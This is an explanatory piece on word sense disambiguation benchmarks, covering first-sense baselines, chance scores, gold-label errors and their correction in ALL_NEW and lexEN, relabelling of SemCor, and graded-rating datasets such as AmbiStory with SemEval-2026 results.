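### Senses per item

Raganato and colleagues measured the ambiguity of each test set as the average number of candidate senses per item.

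| Test set | Average senses per item | First-sense baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 5.4 | 66.8 |
| Senseval-3 | 6.8 | 66.2 |
| SemEval-2007 | 8.5 | 55.2 |
| SemEval-2013 | 4.9 | 63.0 |
| SemEval-2015 | 5.5 | 67.8 |
| ALL | 5.8 | 65.2 |

These averages include the one-sense items. Without them, the figure for ALL would be nearly seven.

Much of the variation comes from the mix of parts of speech in each set. Verbs have 10.4 candidate senses on average, nouns 4.8, adjectives 3.8 and adverbs 3.1. SemEval-2007, the most ambiguous of the five, has only nouns and verbs. The first-sense baseline is 50.3 for verbs and 80.9 for adverbs.

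However, more senses do not always make a test set harder. Senseval-3 has almost two more senses per item than SemEval-2013, yet its baseline is three points higher. The baseline depends on how often a word's first sense occurs, and adding rare senses hardly affects that.

### Why ignoring the context works so well

WordNet's first sense is a correct answer for 65.2% of the items in ALL. Most words are used mainly in one sense, and WordNet's builders ordered the senses using sense-tagged text, so the most common one usually comes first. If a word's five senses account for 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of its uses, a random guess is right 20% of the time, but always choosing the first sense is right 60% of the time, even though it ignores the sentence.

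Philippov and colleagues show that always choosing the first candidate scores 61.6% on lexEN when the candidates are listed in WordNet's order, but 25.2% when the order is random.

Small language models also take advantage of WordNet's order when the definitions are listed that way. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) shuffled the definitions for 16 language models. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 56.3 to 40.4 on ALL_NEW, while GPT-4o lost one point. Philippov and colleagues repeated the test with five recent models, which lost 0.2 points on average.

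Specialised systems can learn from SemCor to prefer common senses. Maru and colleagues tested seven systems, including one that does not train on labelled text, and all seven chose the first sense too often, on 69.0% to 81.1% of the items in ALL.

### What guessing would score

It is tempting to estimate the score from random guessing as one divided by the average number of candidates. For lexEN's 363 reviewed items, with their average of 7.7 candidates, that would give 13% instead of the correct 21%, because chance has to be worked out for each item and then averaged. If item i has kᵢ candidates and one right answer, and there are N items,

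chance = (1/N) Σ 1/kᵢ.

A random guesser's expected score is always higher than one over the average number of candidates, unless every item has the same number. Take two items, one with 2 candidates and one with 18. The average is 10 candidates, and one over that is 10%. But a guesser is right 50% of the time on the first item and 5.6% on the second, or 28% overall. The reviewed items vary even more, from 2 candidates to 49, and the short lists raise the average score far more than the long ones lower it.

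Items with only one sense widen the gap between the score from random guessing and one over the average number of senses. For ALL, one over the average is 17%, but guessing would score at least 30%, including 18 points from one-sense items. If the ambiguous items in ALL are like those in lexEN, where a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, guessing would score nearly 40%.

### Scores without the easy items

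Maru and colleagues report that ESCHER scores 55.2% on the 2,525 items in ALL for which the first sense is wrong. Subtracting these items from its results on the whole of ALL gives its score on the rest.

| Items in ALL | Number | ESCHER's score |
|---|---|---|
| One listed sense | 1,301 | 100% |
| Several senses, first one correct | 3,427 | 92% |
| Several senses, first one wrong | 2,525 | 55% |
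| All | 7,253 | 80.7% |

A system's overall score depends on the mix of items in the test. The same system would score about 74% on a test that had no one-sense items and where the first sense was right only half the time.

The 55% is a slightly harsh measure, because it covers only items where the word's more common sense is wrong, and favouring that sense is reasonable when a sentence gives few clues. But ESCHER also makes mistakes where the clues are plain. In a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind in the USA", it took "wind" to mean moving air rather than a force that influences events.

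Removing easy items can also change which system scores higher. GlossBERT, which scores each definition against the sentence, gets 76.9 on ALL, while Generationary, which writes its own definition of the word, gets 76.3. On the items where the first sense is wrong, Generationary leads by 48.4 to 45.0.

### Macro-averaged F1

Macro-averaging, which scores each sense separately before averaging, reduces the weight of common senses without removing any items. Each sense's score is still 2C/(A + N), but A is now the number of times the system chose that sense, N the number of times it was the gold label, and C the number of times the system chose it correctly.

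Suppose a word occurs 100 times, 90 in its first sense and 10 in its second, and a system always answers with the first. Its micro-averaged score is 90%. Its F1 is 180/190, or 94.7%, on the first sense and zero on the second, so its macro average is 47.4%. The macro average makes it much easier to see that the system cannot tell the senses apart.

On ALL, ESCHER's macro average is 76.4, about four points below its micro average. For SyntagRank, the system that chose the first sense most often, the macro average is 64.1, almost eight points below its micro average of 71.7. Maru and colleagues publish scoring programs for both averages.

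A macro average is not always lower than a micro average, because it corrects for how often senses occur, not how difficult they are. If a rare sense appears several times in a test and a system misses it every time, the micro average falls more.

### Rare senses in 42D

Maru and colleagues built 42D to test rare senses directly. Its 370 items come from British National Corpus texts in 42 subject areas. In every item, the right answer is neither the first sense in WordNet nor a sense that occurs in SemCor, so the first-sense baseline scores zero.

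ESCHER was the best of the seven systems, with a micro average of 54.1 and a macro average of 58.9. ARES, which represents each sense as a vector and picks the nearest, scored 2.3 points higher than Generationary on ALL_NEW but 11.1 points lower on 42D. Generationary was also trained on other dictionaries, which probably helped with senses that SemCor lacks.

Those results are from 2022, and language models have since done much better. The table combines them with scores from Meconi and colleagues, who asked models to choose a definition without giving them worked examples. The last column shows scores on hardEN, a set of items that all seven of the 2022 systems missed.

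| System | ALL_NEW | 42D | hardEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 79.0 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Generationary | 76.7 | 48.9 | 0 |
| BEM | 79.5 | 47.8 | 0 |
| ESCHER | 81.6 | 54.1 | 0 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 56.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 24.3 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 76.8 | 45.6 |

Meconi and colleagues list 58.9 for ESCHER and 53.2 for BEM on 42D. These are the macro averages from 2022, so the table has the micro averages instead. Their figure for ConSeC may also be a macro average.

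Gemma 2 9B is the most striking case, scoring below ESCHER on ALL_NEW but almost 16 points above it on 42D. The comparison is not quite like for like, because "unseen in training" refers to SemCor. A language model is trained on vastly more text, which probably includes most of these senses, though without labels. So 42D tests whether a specialised system can handle senses it has no examples of, and whether a language model's broad knowledge extends to uncommon senses.

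Better training data can also fix much of the weakness. BEM's score on 42D rose by 23 points when Philippov and colleagues retrained it on a version of SemCor relabelled by GPT-5.5. On ALL and ALL_NEW, the three systems they retrained improved by 12 to 18 points where the first sense was wrong and lost up to about three points where it was right. This suggests that training on SemCor's original labels had made the systems choose the first sense too often.

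### The items that every system missed

HardEN contains 476 items, which Maru and colleagues drew from ALL_NEW, 42D and a corrected test set from 2010. The other 5,766 items, which at least one of the seven systems got right, form a set called softEN. ESCHER scores 86.8 on softEN.

Many of the shared errors occur because the systems choose the first sense too often. In a similar set of 541 items from the original ALL, the first sense was right for only 2%, but the systems chose it for between 63% and 80%. Some of the apparent errors come from wrong gold labels, which are unusually common among such items.

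Maru and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training ESCHER on one machine-written example per sense, so that all senses were equally frequent. Its score rose from 0 to 33.6 on hardEN and from 54.1 to 60.3 on 42D, but fell from 86.8 to 64.3 on softEN. A weighted vote among the systems scored higher than the original ESCHER on ALL_NEW (82.3 against 81.6) but lower on 42D (48.9 against 54.1).

The zeros in the table reflect only how the set was made. If someone collected the items that GPT-4o gets wrong, GPT-4o would score zero on them, and ConSeC would no doubt get some right. ConSeC's score of 7.4 is a little more informative because ConSeC was not one of the seven systems used to build the set, but it extends ESCHER and probably shares many of its errors. 42D is better evidence that language models handle rare senses well, because its builders chose the items without looking at any system's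 mistakes.

HardEN is more useful for showing that systems with similar total scores can have different strengths. ConSeC scores 83.0 on ALL_NEW and GPT-4o scores 82.3. On the 4,582 items outside hardEN, ConSeC leads by 88.5 to 85.0. These scores imply that ConSeC gets about 8% of the 335 hardEN items right and GPT-4o about 45%.

### Easy and undecidable items in one score

Unlike the one-sense items, some items have a sense that nobody can determine from the text. One sentence in ALL_NEW mentions "fundamental insights" into the workings of cancer. WordNet has one sense of "fundamental" for basic principles and another for far-reaching effects, and a lexicographer who reviewed the item wrote that both fit perfectly. Philippov and colleagues removed 56 items from lexEN because the three reviewers all disagreed or at least two found no possible answer.

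Let e be the share of items that every system gets right, u the share that are undecidable, h the rate at which a system happens to match the gold label on those, and a its accuracy on the rest. Its score is

S = e + uh + (1 − e − u)a.

Suppose that 18% of items are free, as in ALL, and 5% are undecidable, and that a system matches the label on half of the undecidable ones. A system that is right on 60% of the remaining items scores 66.7%, which overstates its accuracy on them, while one that is right on 95% scores 93.7%, which understates it. Even a system that is right on all of them scores only 97.5%. The score equals accuracy on the remaining items at about 89%. A ten-point difference between systems on those items becomes 7.7 points in the total score.

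GPT-5.5's 95.6% on lexEN is an average of this kind, although lexEN has no one-sense items. GPT-5.5 scores about 97.6% on the 4,554 items that the lexicographers did not review and 66.1% on the 307 that they reviewed and kept. On 183 of those 307, one of the three lexicographers did not choose the gold label.

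## Errors in the gold labels and the effect of correcting them

Some gold labels are plainly wrong. A news article in the SemEval-2013 test set mentions "close ties with the Iraqi Oil Ministry", and the gold label for "ties" was originally the sense for a contest that ends with the scores level. Replacing it with the sense for a social or business relationship permanently fixes the item.

Relabelling would not settle the sense of "says" in "says Ray White", because the article doesn't indicate whether the scientist spoke or wrote. A new annotator could only replace one defensible sense with another. But mistakes and arbitrary choices look the same in the data, because in both cases a second annotator picks a different sense from the first. Anyone who corrects a benchmark therefore has to show that the new labels are better, not just that another annotator preferred them.

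### What one linguist found in ALL

Maru and colleagues asked a linguist with long experience of WordNet to check the labels of 5,523 items in ALL, which excluded the one-sense items and SemEval-2007. The linguist saw each item's existing label and gave one of six verdicts. Two of the examples below ("boundaries" and "nurseries") come from a 2010 test set that the linguist checked at the same time.

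| Verdict | Share of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged | 72.6% | |
| Label kept, one or more senses added | 9.4% | A second sense of "boundaries" in the map caption |
| Wrong sense | 8.0% | "Close ties" as drawn contests |
| No suitable sense in WordNet | 6.8% | Mangroves as "nurseries" for fish, labelled as greenhouses |
| Wrong word division or dictionary form | 2.9% | "Kingdom" in "United Kingdom", treated as a separate word |
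| Wrong part of speech | 0.3% | "Defeat" in "immune to defeat", treated as a verb |

To turn these verdicts into an agreement figure, Maru's team set aside the bottom three rows, where the linguist objected to WordNet or to the way software had prepared the text. Those rows make up 10.0% of the items, which leaves 90.0%. The linguist accepted the existing label on 72.6% + 9.4%, or 82.0%, so the agreement is

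82.0 / 90.0 = 91.1%.

The paper offers this as a new estimate of human performance, more than ten points above the traditional 80%, but it is weak evidence because accepting a label is easier than choosing one independently. Suppose two senses fit equally well in a fifth of the items. Two people labeling independently would match on half of those items, so if they agreed on everything else, their overall agreement would be 90%. A reviewer shown either of the two senses as the existing label would have no reason to object, so agreement would be 100%.

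The 9.4% of items with added senses are probably cases of this sort. If the linguist had labeled them from scratch with one sense each, they might often have chosen the added sense. In the extreme case where they always did, agreement would have been 72.6/90.0, or 80.7%, almost exactly the old figure.

In the same paper's one blind comparison, a second linguist labelled all 370 items of 42D without seeing the first linguist's choices, and the two agreed on 79.6%. 42D is harder than ALL because it leaves out every word's most common sense. That must explain some of the 11-point gap, but nobody has measured how much comes from the visible labels.

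Only one linguist judged the labels and then wrote the new ones, so ALL_NEW depends on that person's reading of each disputed sentence.

The audit is better evidence that bad labels exist and of where to find them. Among 500 items that all seven tested systems had missed, the linguist found a wrong sense in 17.8% and no suitable sense in 14.2%. In the rest of the test set, the figures were 7.0% and 6.1%. Even so, the linguist left the label unchanged on 44.6% of the 500, so a large share of these failures were real system errors.

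The new labels raised the seven systems' scores by 1.6 to 3.6 points and did not change their ranking. Part of that rise was guaranteed, because adding a gold sense cannot lower a system's score.

### How lexEN's builders corrected the labels again

Philippov and colleagues started from ALL_NEW. Paying three lexicographers to reread all 4,917 items would have been expensive, so they used models to pick out the doubtful ones and asked people to judge only those. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) had used a similar method to search ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that did not fit a trained model's predictions, and five paid workers judged each flagged item, or only a sample of them in the two largest sets. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels.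 The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in these test sets are wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches.

For lexEN, eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items where at least six of the eight answers differed from the label went to the lexicographers. A threshold of five would have added another 59 items, and 867 items had at least one answer that differed from the label. SANDWiCH and a program that chooses among five other systems' answers helped only to grade how strongly the panel agreed on an alternative.

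The three lexicographers then judged these items blind, and the researchers settled the labels by the two-of-three rule they had fixed in advance. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for 124 items, and two of the three agreed on another 183. The researchers removed the other 56 items from the benchmark, 27 because at least two lexicographers found no possible answer and 29 because no two lexicographers agreed.

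Of the 307 items that stayed, 211 got a new label and 96 kept the old one. The remaining 4,554 items in lexEN have their ALL_NEW labels, which no lexicographer checked.

One correction again concerns "fields", in a report that American companies had won "stakes in just two of the 10 auctioned fields". ALL_NEW labelled these as cleared, usually enclosed farmland, the same sense that lexEN gives the fields around the church. All three lexicographers chose the sense of a region with something valuable under the ground, as did GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude. The ALL_NEW label was an ordinary mistake that remained after one round of correction.

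Other changes are much smaller. In a phrase about talks during "the past week", the reviewers changed the sense of "week" from a period of seven days starting on Sunday to any period of seven days. They changed one "however" from the sense "despite anything to the contrary" to "by contrast". Only 124 items had unanimous support, so at least 87 of the 211 new labels were decided by a two-to-one vote. Three other lexicographers would probably have decided some of those differently.

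The word "mute" shows why some items had to be removed. A newspaper writer suggests it would help if "our political leaders were mute", plainly meaning that they should choose to keep quiet. WordNet has no sense for that, and all three lexicographers declined to answer. The nearest sense is "unable to speak because of hereditary deafness". ALL_NEW still counted one of the available senses as correct.

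Fixed phrases such as "even as" caused similar problems. A few items had problems in the text itself. In one, a French politician looks for "missing points of growth", and a reviewer noted that the translator had added "points". Maru's linguist had already looked for items without a suitable sense, so one careful pass doesn't find them all.

### The same answers scored three times

To see how the corrections affect a leaderboard, Philippov's team scored each system's answers to the 4,861 lexEN items against three sets of labels. The answers stay the same, so any change in a score comes from the labels.

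| System | Original ALL labels | ALL_NEW labels | lexEN labels | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2 | 88.1 | 90.7 | +8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | +6.5 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 | −1.4 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | +3.1 |
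| ESCHER | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 | +3.7 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 | +3.1 |
| First-sense baseline | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | +2.7 |

GPT-5.5's apparent error rate falls by about 70%, from 14.6% on the original labels to 4.4% on lexEN, while ConSeC's falls only from 18.2% to 15.1%. The gap between the two systems is less than four points on the original labels, which suggests broadly similar quality, but it grows to almost eleven points on lexEN.

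Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.5's score by ten points and ConSeC's by three. More accurate systems should gain more from better labels, but the difference should be much smaller than this. If the errors in the old labels were unrelated to the systems' own errors, the noise formula would predict a gain of nearly nine points for ConSeC, given GPT-5.5's gain. A likely reason for the shortfall is that ConSeC often chose the same wrong senses as the original annotators, so it lost points on some corrected labels while gaining points on others.

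SANDWiCH is the extreme case, as it leads the table on the oldest labels, loses ground at each correction, and finishes more than ten points behind GPT-5.5. *SANDWiCH* (Guzman-Olivares, Quijano-Sanchez and Liberatore, 2025) reports 89.0 on the whole of ALL. Without the one-sense items that comes to 86.6, so the re-scored answers seem to match the published ones.

Their description of the training suggests one possible explanation. The part of SANDWiCH that shortlists candidate senses learned from SemCor "combined with datasets from" Raganato and colleagues' collection, which also supplies the test. They don't say which datasets they used. It may have been only SemEval-2007, the usual tuning set, which is not in lexEN. But if the training data included test items, the system could have learned old errors along with the right answers.

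Nobody has confirmed this, and there are reasons to doubt it. The shortlist can hold up to 30 senses, so other parts of the system make the final choice. SANDWiCH also scores 77.1 on 42D, which it could not have achieved by learning ALL's labels, because 42D's items are not in ALL.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of systems in the newer comparison, but not the ranking of the seven systems in the 2022 audit. Those seven had similar weaknesses, and six of them were trained on SemCor. The newer comparison includes language models trained mostly on ordinary text, which were therefore less likely to repeat SemCor's mistakes. For example, GPT-4o-mini scores below BEM and ESCHER on the original labels but above both on the corrected ones.

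Northcutt and colleagues found signs of the same thing in image recognition. They compared 34 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking. But on just the images whose labels were corrected, the ranking nearly reversed. A large network called NASNet fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while a small one, ResNet-18, rose from last to first. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at learning the patterns in labelling errors. The corrected images were only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the total much. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

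Coarse senses help separate outright mistakes from fine shades of meaning. When lexEN labels replace ALL_NEW labels, GPT-5.5 gains another 3.8 points with fine senses but only 1.3 points with Glite's groups. So roughly a third of that gain comes from corrections like the one to the auctioned fields, where the old and new labels belong to different groups. The rest comes from changes between closely related senses. Some of these changes surely fix real mistakes, but another panel of experts would also be most likely to disagree about them.

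### Whether the models chose their own corrections

The lexicographers could change a label only if GPT-5.5's answer differed from it. Each change therefore had a good chance of raising GPT-5.5's score and almost no chance of lowering it. If GPT-5.5 made the same mistake as ALL_NEW, the lexicographers never saw the item. Northcutt's ImageNet result has a similar weakness, because the program that flagged the images used ResNet-50's predictions. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second on the corrected images, partly because of how the images were selected.

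Philippov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer several replies. One is a count of the answers whose grade changed when they replaced the ALL_NEW labels with lexEN's. For GPT-5.5, 190 answers went from wrong to right and 5 went from right to wrong. For ConSeC the numbers were 113 and 79, and for BEM 95 and 79.

The ratio of 190 to 5 is less impressive than it looks. If the reviewers had tossed a coin each time between the old label and GPT-5.5's answer, about half of the 307 labels would have changed, and GPT-5.5 would have gained around 150 answers and lost hardly any. It is more informative to compare the 190 times the reviewers moved to GPT-5.5's answer with the 96 times they kept the old label. Coin tosses would almost never produce a split that uneven, and the reviewers did not know which sense came from the model, so the split is good evidence that most of their changes were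 improvements. It doesn't cover errors that nobody flagged.

Models from families outside the panel also scored higher with the lexEN labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8 points and Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 was released after the flagging ended, so it could not have influenced which items the lexicographers saw. If GPT-5.5 had an advantage of its own, these differences suggest it was roughly half a point to a point.

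The selection may still favour language models in general, because they tend to give the same answers. On the 307 items, kappa between pairs of models was 0.788, compared with 0.600 between pairs of lexicographers. Gemini and Claude could therefore benefit from GPT-5.5's choices even though they took no part in the selection. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. In a sentence about the "underlying causes" of vomiting, the panel's most common answer was a sense about basic principles. All three lexicographers rejected it and kept the existing label, "in the nature of something though not readily apparent".

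The 2022 correction is less affected by this problem because one linguist went through every item, and no language model decided which ones to check. Switching from the original labels to ALL_NEW still raised the scores of the three leading language models by 6.3 to 6.9 points, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 for ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM. The flagging for lexEN therefore can't be the main reason language models gain more from corrected labels. Apart from selection, the language models may have seen some of the ALL_NEW labels in training, since the labels were public before these models came out.

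Nobody reviewed 4,554 of the items, but five model families from outside the panel answered them. All five rejected the existing label on only 16 items (0.35%), and at least four agreed on a different sense for 51 (1.1%). These low rates don't show that the unreviewed labels are correct, because a model with the same misconception as the annotator will agree with a wrong label.

A search of this kind can miss many errors, as it did in ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine one unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 categories, and 16% of the labels had a problem. That raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. In most of these cases the given label was correct, but so was an alternative (9.1% of the photographs), much as two senses can fit one sentence. Neither label applied to 3.7% of the photographs, and the alternative should have replaced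 the given label for 3.2%.

Only a random audit could establish how many errors remain in lexEN. Lexicographers would have to label a random sample of the unreviewed items without seeing the existing labels or any highlighted senses. Even 300 items would help. If 9 of them had errors, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.6% and 5.6%. GPT-5.5 misses about 2.4% of the unreviewed items, so any error rate in that range would change how to interpret its score. Philippov's team intend to collect such a sample. They also suggest a second review without highlights, since they did not measure whether the highlighting influenced the lexicographers.

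### Errors in the training corpus

If test labels contain mistakes, training labels probably do too. Philippov's team had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor for $866. The model changed 21.3% of the labels overall and 29.9% of the verb labels. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, changed 21.9% overall, with nearly the same pattern across parts of speech. The researchers take this as a sign that both models found the same flaws in the corpus. This is weak evidence, because the models could have changed different words at similar rates.

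These percentages are not error rates, because no lexicographer checked the new labels. In the phrase "improved employee morale", GPT-5.5 replaced the sense "made more desirable or valuable or profitable" with "become or made better in quality", which seems to fit better. But it also changed "restricting" from placing restrictions on something to placing limits on it, and it's hard to say that the original label was a mistake.

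The researchers then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on the labels from GPT-5.5 and changed nothing else. The table gives each system's score with the original training labels, then with the new ones. ConSeC's score with the original labels is lower than in the earlier comparison because this version was trained only on SemCor.

| System | ALL, original labels | ALL_NEW | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
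| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 | 78.9 → 86.8 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 | 81.3 → 88.1 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 | 83.3 → 90.7 |

The gains are largest on lexEN, but they could partly reflect GPT-5.5's influence on both the training and test labels, since it helped select which lexEN labels to review for correction. The original ALL labels avoid this problem because people chose them years before GPT-5.5 existed, and the retrained systems still gain 2.4 to 3.4 points on them. Training on Gemma's labels gave gains of 2.0 to 2.5 points on the same test.

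A system that learned to imitate GPT-5.5 well would be expected to improve in this way, because GPT-5.5 matches the original test labels more often than BEM, ESCHER or ConSeC do. Philippov's team therefore go too far when they argue that mere imitation could not produce the improvement. The experiment does show that GPT-5.5's labels are a better guide to the judgements of independent human annotators than SemCor's labels are. It does not show how many of the roughly 48,000 changes corrected a mistake and how many only made the labels more consistent, which would also make them easier to learn from.

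SemCor's taggers seem to have chosen the first sense too readily. The first sense accounts for 73.7% of the original labels, but only 68.1% after relabeling by GPT-5.5. This fits with the gains, which came from items where the first sense is wrong.

For years the best specialised systems had scored between about 79 and 83 on ALL. To compare the effects of design and labels, the researchers updated BEM, a 2020 system, with a newer language model, more surrounding text and a current training method. On the original SemCor labels, the new design raised the score on ALL from 77.7 to 80.8. Better labels raised the old design's score to 81.1, so they helped about as much as several years of progress in design. Using both the new design and the better labels raised the score to 83.6.

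## Benchmarks that accept graded or multiple answers

Correcting labels and merging senses both aim to reduce disagreement. Some benchmarks instead keep the disagreement and have systems predict it. They record ratings, weights or probabilities for several senses, and a system does well if it spreads its answer across those senses as people do.

### Ratings for every sense

In the scheme that Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord developed from 2009 onwards, annotators read a sentence and rate each of the target word's WordNet senses from 1 (does not fit) to 5 (fits completely), rather than choosing one sense. Two senses can both get a 5. For "fields" in a sentence about a church amid the fields, an annotator could give the enclosed farmland sense a 5, the open plain sense a 4 and the battlefield sense a 1.

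Annotators often used the middle of the scale and often gave several senses of a word high ratings in the same sentence. Philippov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that annotators' judgements are graded rather than categorical. The ratings still correlated with the single senses that earlier annotators had chosen, so people were not rating at random. Sometimes the highly rated senses belonged to different coarse groups, so merging senses into these groups would not have removed all of the overlap.

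In a second experiment, annotators saw two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar its meaning was in both. This task needs no dictionary, so WordNet can't be the cause of any remaining disagreement. But any rating scale adds some disagreement of its own, because two people who understand a sentence the same way may still differ over whether to rate a sense 3 or 4.

### Several senses with weights

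SemEval-2013 Task 13, organised by Jurgens and Klapaftis, let an item have several senses, each weighted by how well it applied. Separate measures scored which senses a system chose, how it ranked them and how it weighted them. The first was the Jaccard index, the number of senses that both the system and the annotators chose divided by the number that either chose. If the annotators chose two senses for the "five acres of land" and a system returned only one of them, the system would score 1/2, whereas the scoring program for ALL would have given it full credit.

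This design has a ceiling too, because annotators can disagree about how many senses apply. Suppose everyone accepts the first sense of a word, but only half of annotators would add a second. If the gold answer comes from one annotator, a system that returns only the first sense scores 100% half the time and 50% otherwise, averaging 75%. A system that returns both senses also averages 75%, and no other answer does better.

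### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote treats all annotators alike, although some are more careful than others and some favour particular senses. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) addressed this by applying Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model to a large set of labels from crowd workers. *Crowdsourced Word Sense Annotations and Difficult Words and Examples* (Lopez de Lacalle and Agirre, 2015) describes this dataset, which covers 45 words with 1,000 sentences each and has 20 to 25 labels per sentence.

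The model assumes that each sentence has one right sense, which nobody observes directly. It needs to know how common each sense is, and how often each annotator gives each label when a particular sense is right. Write π(s) for the first quantity and θⱼ(l | s) for the probability that annotator j chooses label l when the right sense is s. The probability of sense s, given everyone's labels, is then proportional to

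π(s) × θ₁(l₁ | s) × θ₂(l₂ | s) × …

Take two senses of "tell", "express in words" and "let something be known", and suppose that the first accounts for 60% of uses. Ann chooses the right sense 90% of the time, whichever it is. Ben and Carl favour the first sense. They choose it 90% of the time when it is right, but also 60% of the time when the second is right. For one sentence, Ann chooses the second sense, and Ben and Carl choose the first:

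- First sense: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0486
- Second sense: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296

The second sense has a probability of 0.1296/(0.0486 + 0.1296), or 73%, although two of the three annotators chose the first. Ben's and Carl's labels are weak evidence because they would probably have chosen the first sense even if the second were correct. If Ben had chosen the second, his label would have been strong evidence, since he rarely chooses it by mistake.

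Nobody knows the annotators' error rates beforehand, so the program starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote. It uses these labels to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each sense. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The 73% is the probability that the second sense is the right one, not the share of readers who would choose it. Suppose 25 annotators, each right 70% of the time, split 15 to 10 between two equally common senses. The odds in favour of the majority's sense are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the model gives it a probability of nearly 99%. It would give the same probability even if readers really were divided 60/40 over that sentence and would remain so.

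Lopez de Lacalle and Agirre measured the remaining uncertainty on a scale from 0 (one sense is certain) to 1 (all senses are equally likely). The average across a word's sentences was never above 0.13, even for "tell", "know" and "say". Most of the uncertain sentences they inspected involved closely related senses. For example, two uses of "told" that are hard to distinguish had different most likely senses: "express in words" when a spokesperson told a student newspaper something, and "let something be known" when someone told a Berlin radio station something.

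They also tested how this uncertainty affects a system called It Makes Sense, one of the best of its time. For 30 of the 45 words, preliminary tests had shown better results when uncertain sentences were left out of the training data. On these words, the system's final score was 70.4 with all the data, 72.2 without the uncertain test sentences, and 73.3 when uncertain sentences were also left out of the training data. Across all 45 words, scores correlated more strongly with annotators' uncertainty (−0.38) than with the number of senses (−0.26), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance with so few words.

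For these tests, the researchers kept only the most likely sense for each sentence as its gold label. A benchmark could instead give a system credit equal to the probability of the sense it chooses. Then the best possible score on the sentence that Ann, Ben and Carl labelled would be 73%.

### Short stories with two possible senses

Most of the disagreements so far concern closely related senses. Gehring and Roth (2025), in *AmbiStory*, collected ratings for words whose senses are usually far apart in meaning, such as "date" as a romantic meeting and as a fruit. They took pairs of senses from a collection of puns and asked crowd workers to write sentences in which both were possible. GPT-4o wrote three opening sentences for each, and two other workers each added an ending that favoured one of the senses.

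In one set-up, a couple who grow their own fruit are running out of it, "so they went out for a date". They go to a supermarket in one ending and a Hawaiian restaurant in the other. Each of the 633 set-ups has three versions, one with each ending and one with no ending, for a total of 1,899 stories. Each story has two senses to rate, which makes 3,798 items.

At least five people rated each item from 1 (the sense is impossible) to 5 (it is the only plausible one), with 3 meaning that the sense is as plausible as others. They saw only the sense they were rating and had to think of the alternatives themselves. Gehring and Roth report 19,701 ratings in the abstract in the ACL Anthology, an online archive, but 19,049 in the text of their paper.

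Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.506. Islam and Erana (2026) point out in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* that in 17% to 18% of the development and test items, one person rated a sense 1 and another rated it 5. Merging close senses would do little to reduce this disagreement, because few of the pairs are close.

Some raters apparently overlooked the rarer sense. When hotel blankets were described as "pretty lousy", everyone gave "very bad" a 5, but "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s. Raters also differed over how ambiguous a story was, so some chose an extreme rating where others chose a middle one. Ratings varied about as much with an ending as without, although Gehring and Roth expected the endings to reduce disagreement. The stories were meant to be ambiguous, so these figures don't show how often people disagree about ambiguous words in ordinary text.

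### Scores in the 2026 competition

In Task 5 of SemEval 2026, systems predict the average rating of each AmbiStory item and are scored on two measures. Spearman's correlation compares how the system and the raters order the items, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. "Accuracy within standard deviation" is the share of predictions that differ from the item's average rating by no more than one standard deviation of its ratings, or one point if that is larger.

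The accuracy measure can give odd results. If five people rate a sense 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. A prediction of 3 counts as correct although nobody gave that rating, while predictions of 1 and 5 count as wrong although three of the five people gave one or the other. The measure is also lenient, since a program that always answers 4 scores 56%.

| System | Spearman's correlation | Accuracy within standard deviation |
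|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, four examples | 0.491 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training on AmbiStory, four examples | 0.751 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.756 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek-V3, four examples | 0.767 | 0.816 |
| Best human rater in each group | 0.834 | 0.892 |
| Islam and Erana's entry (fourth place) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Islam and Erana, with four more models added later | 0.85 | 0.92 |
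| SRCB (winner) | 0.86 | 0.93 |

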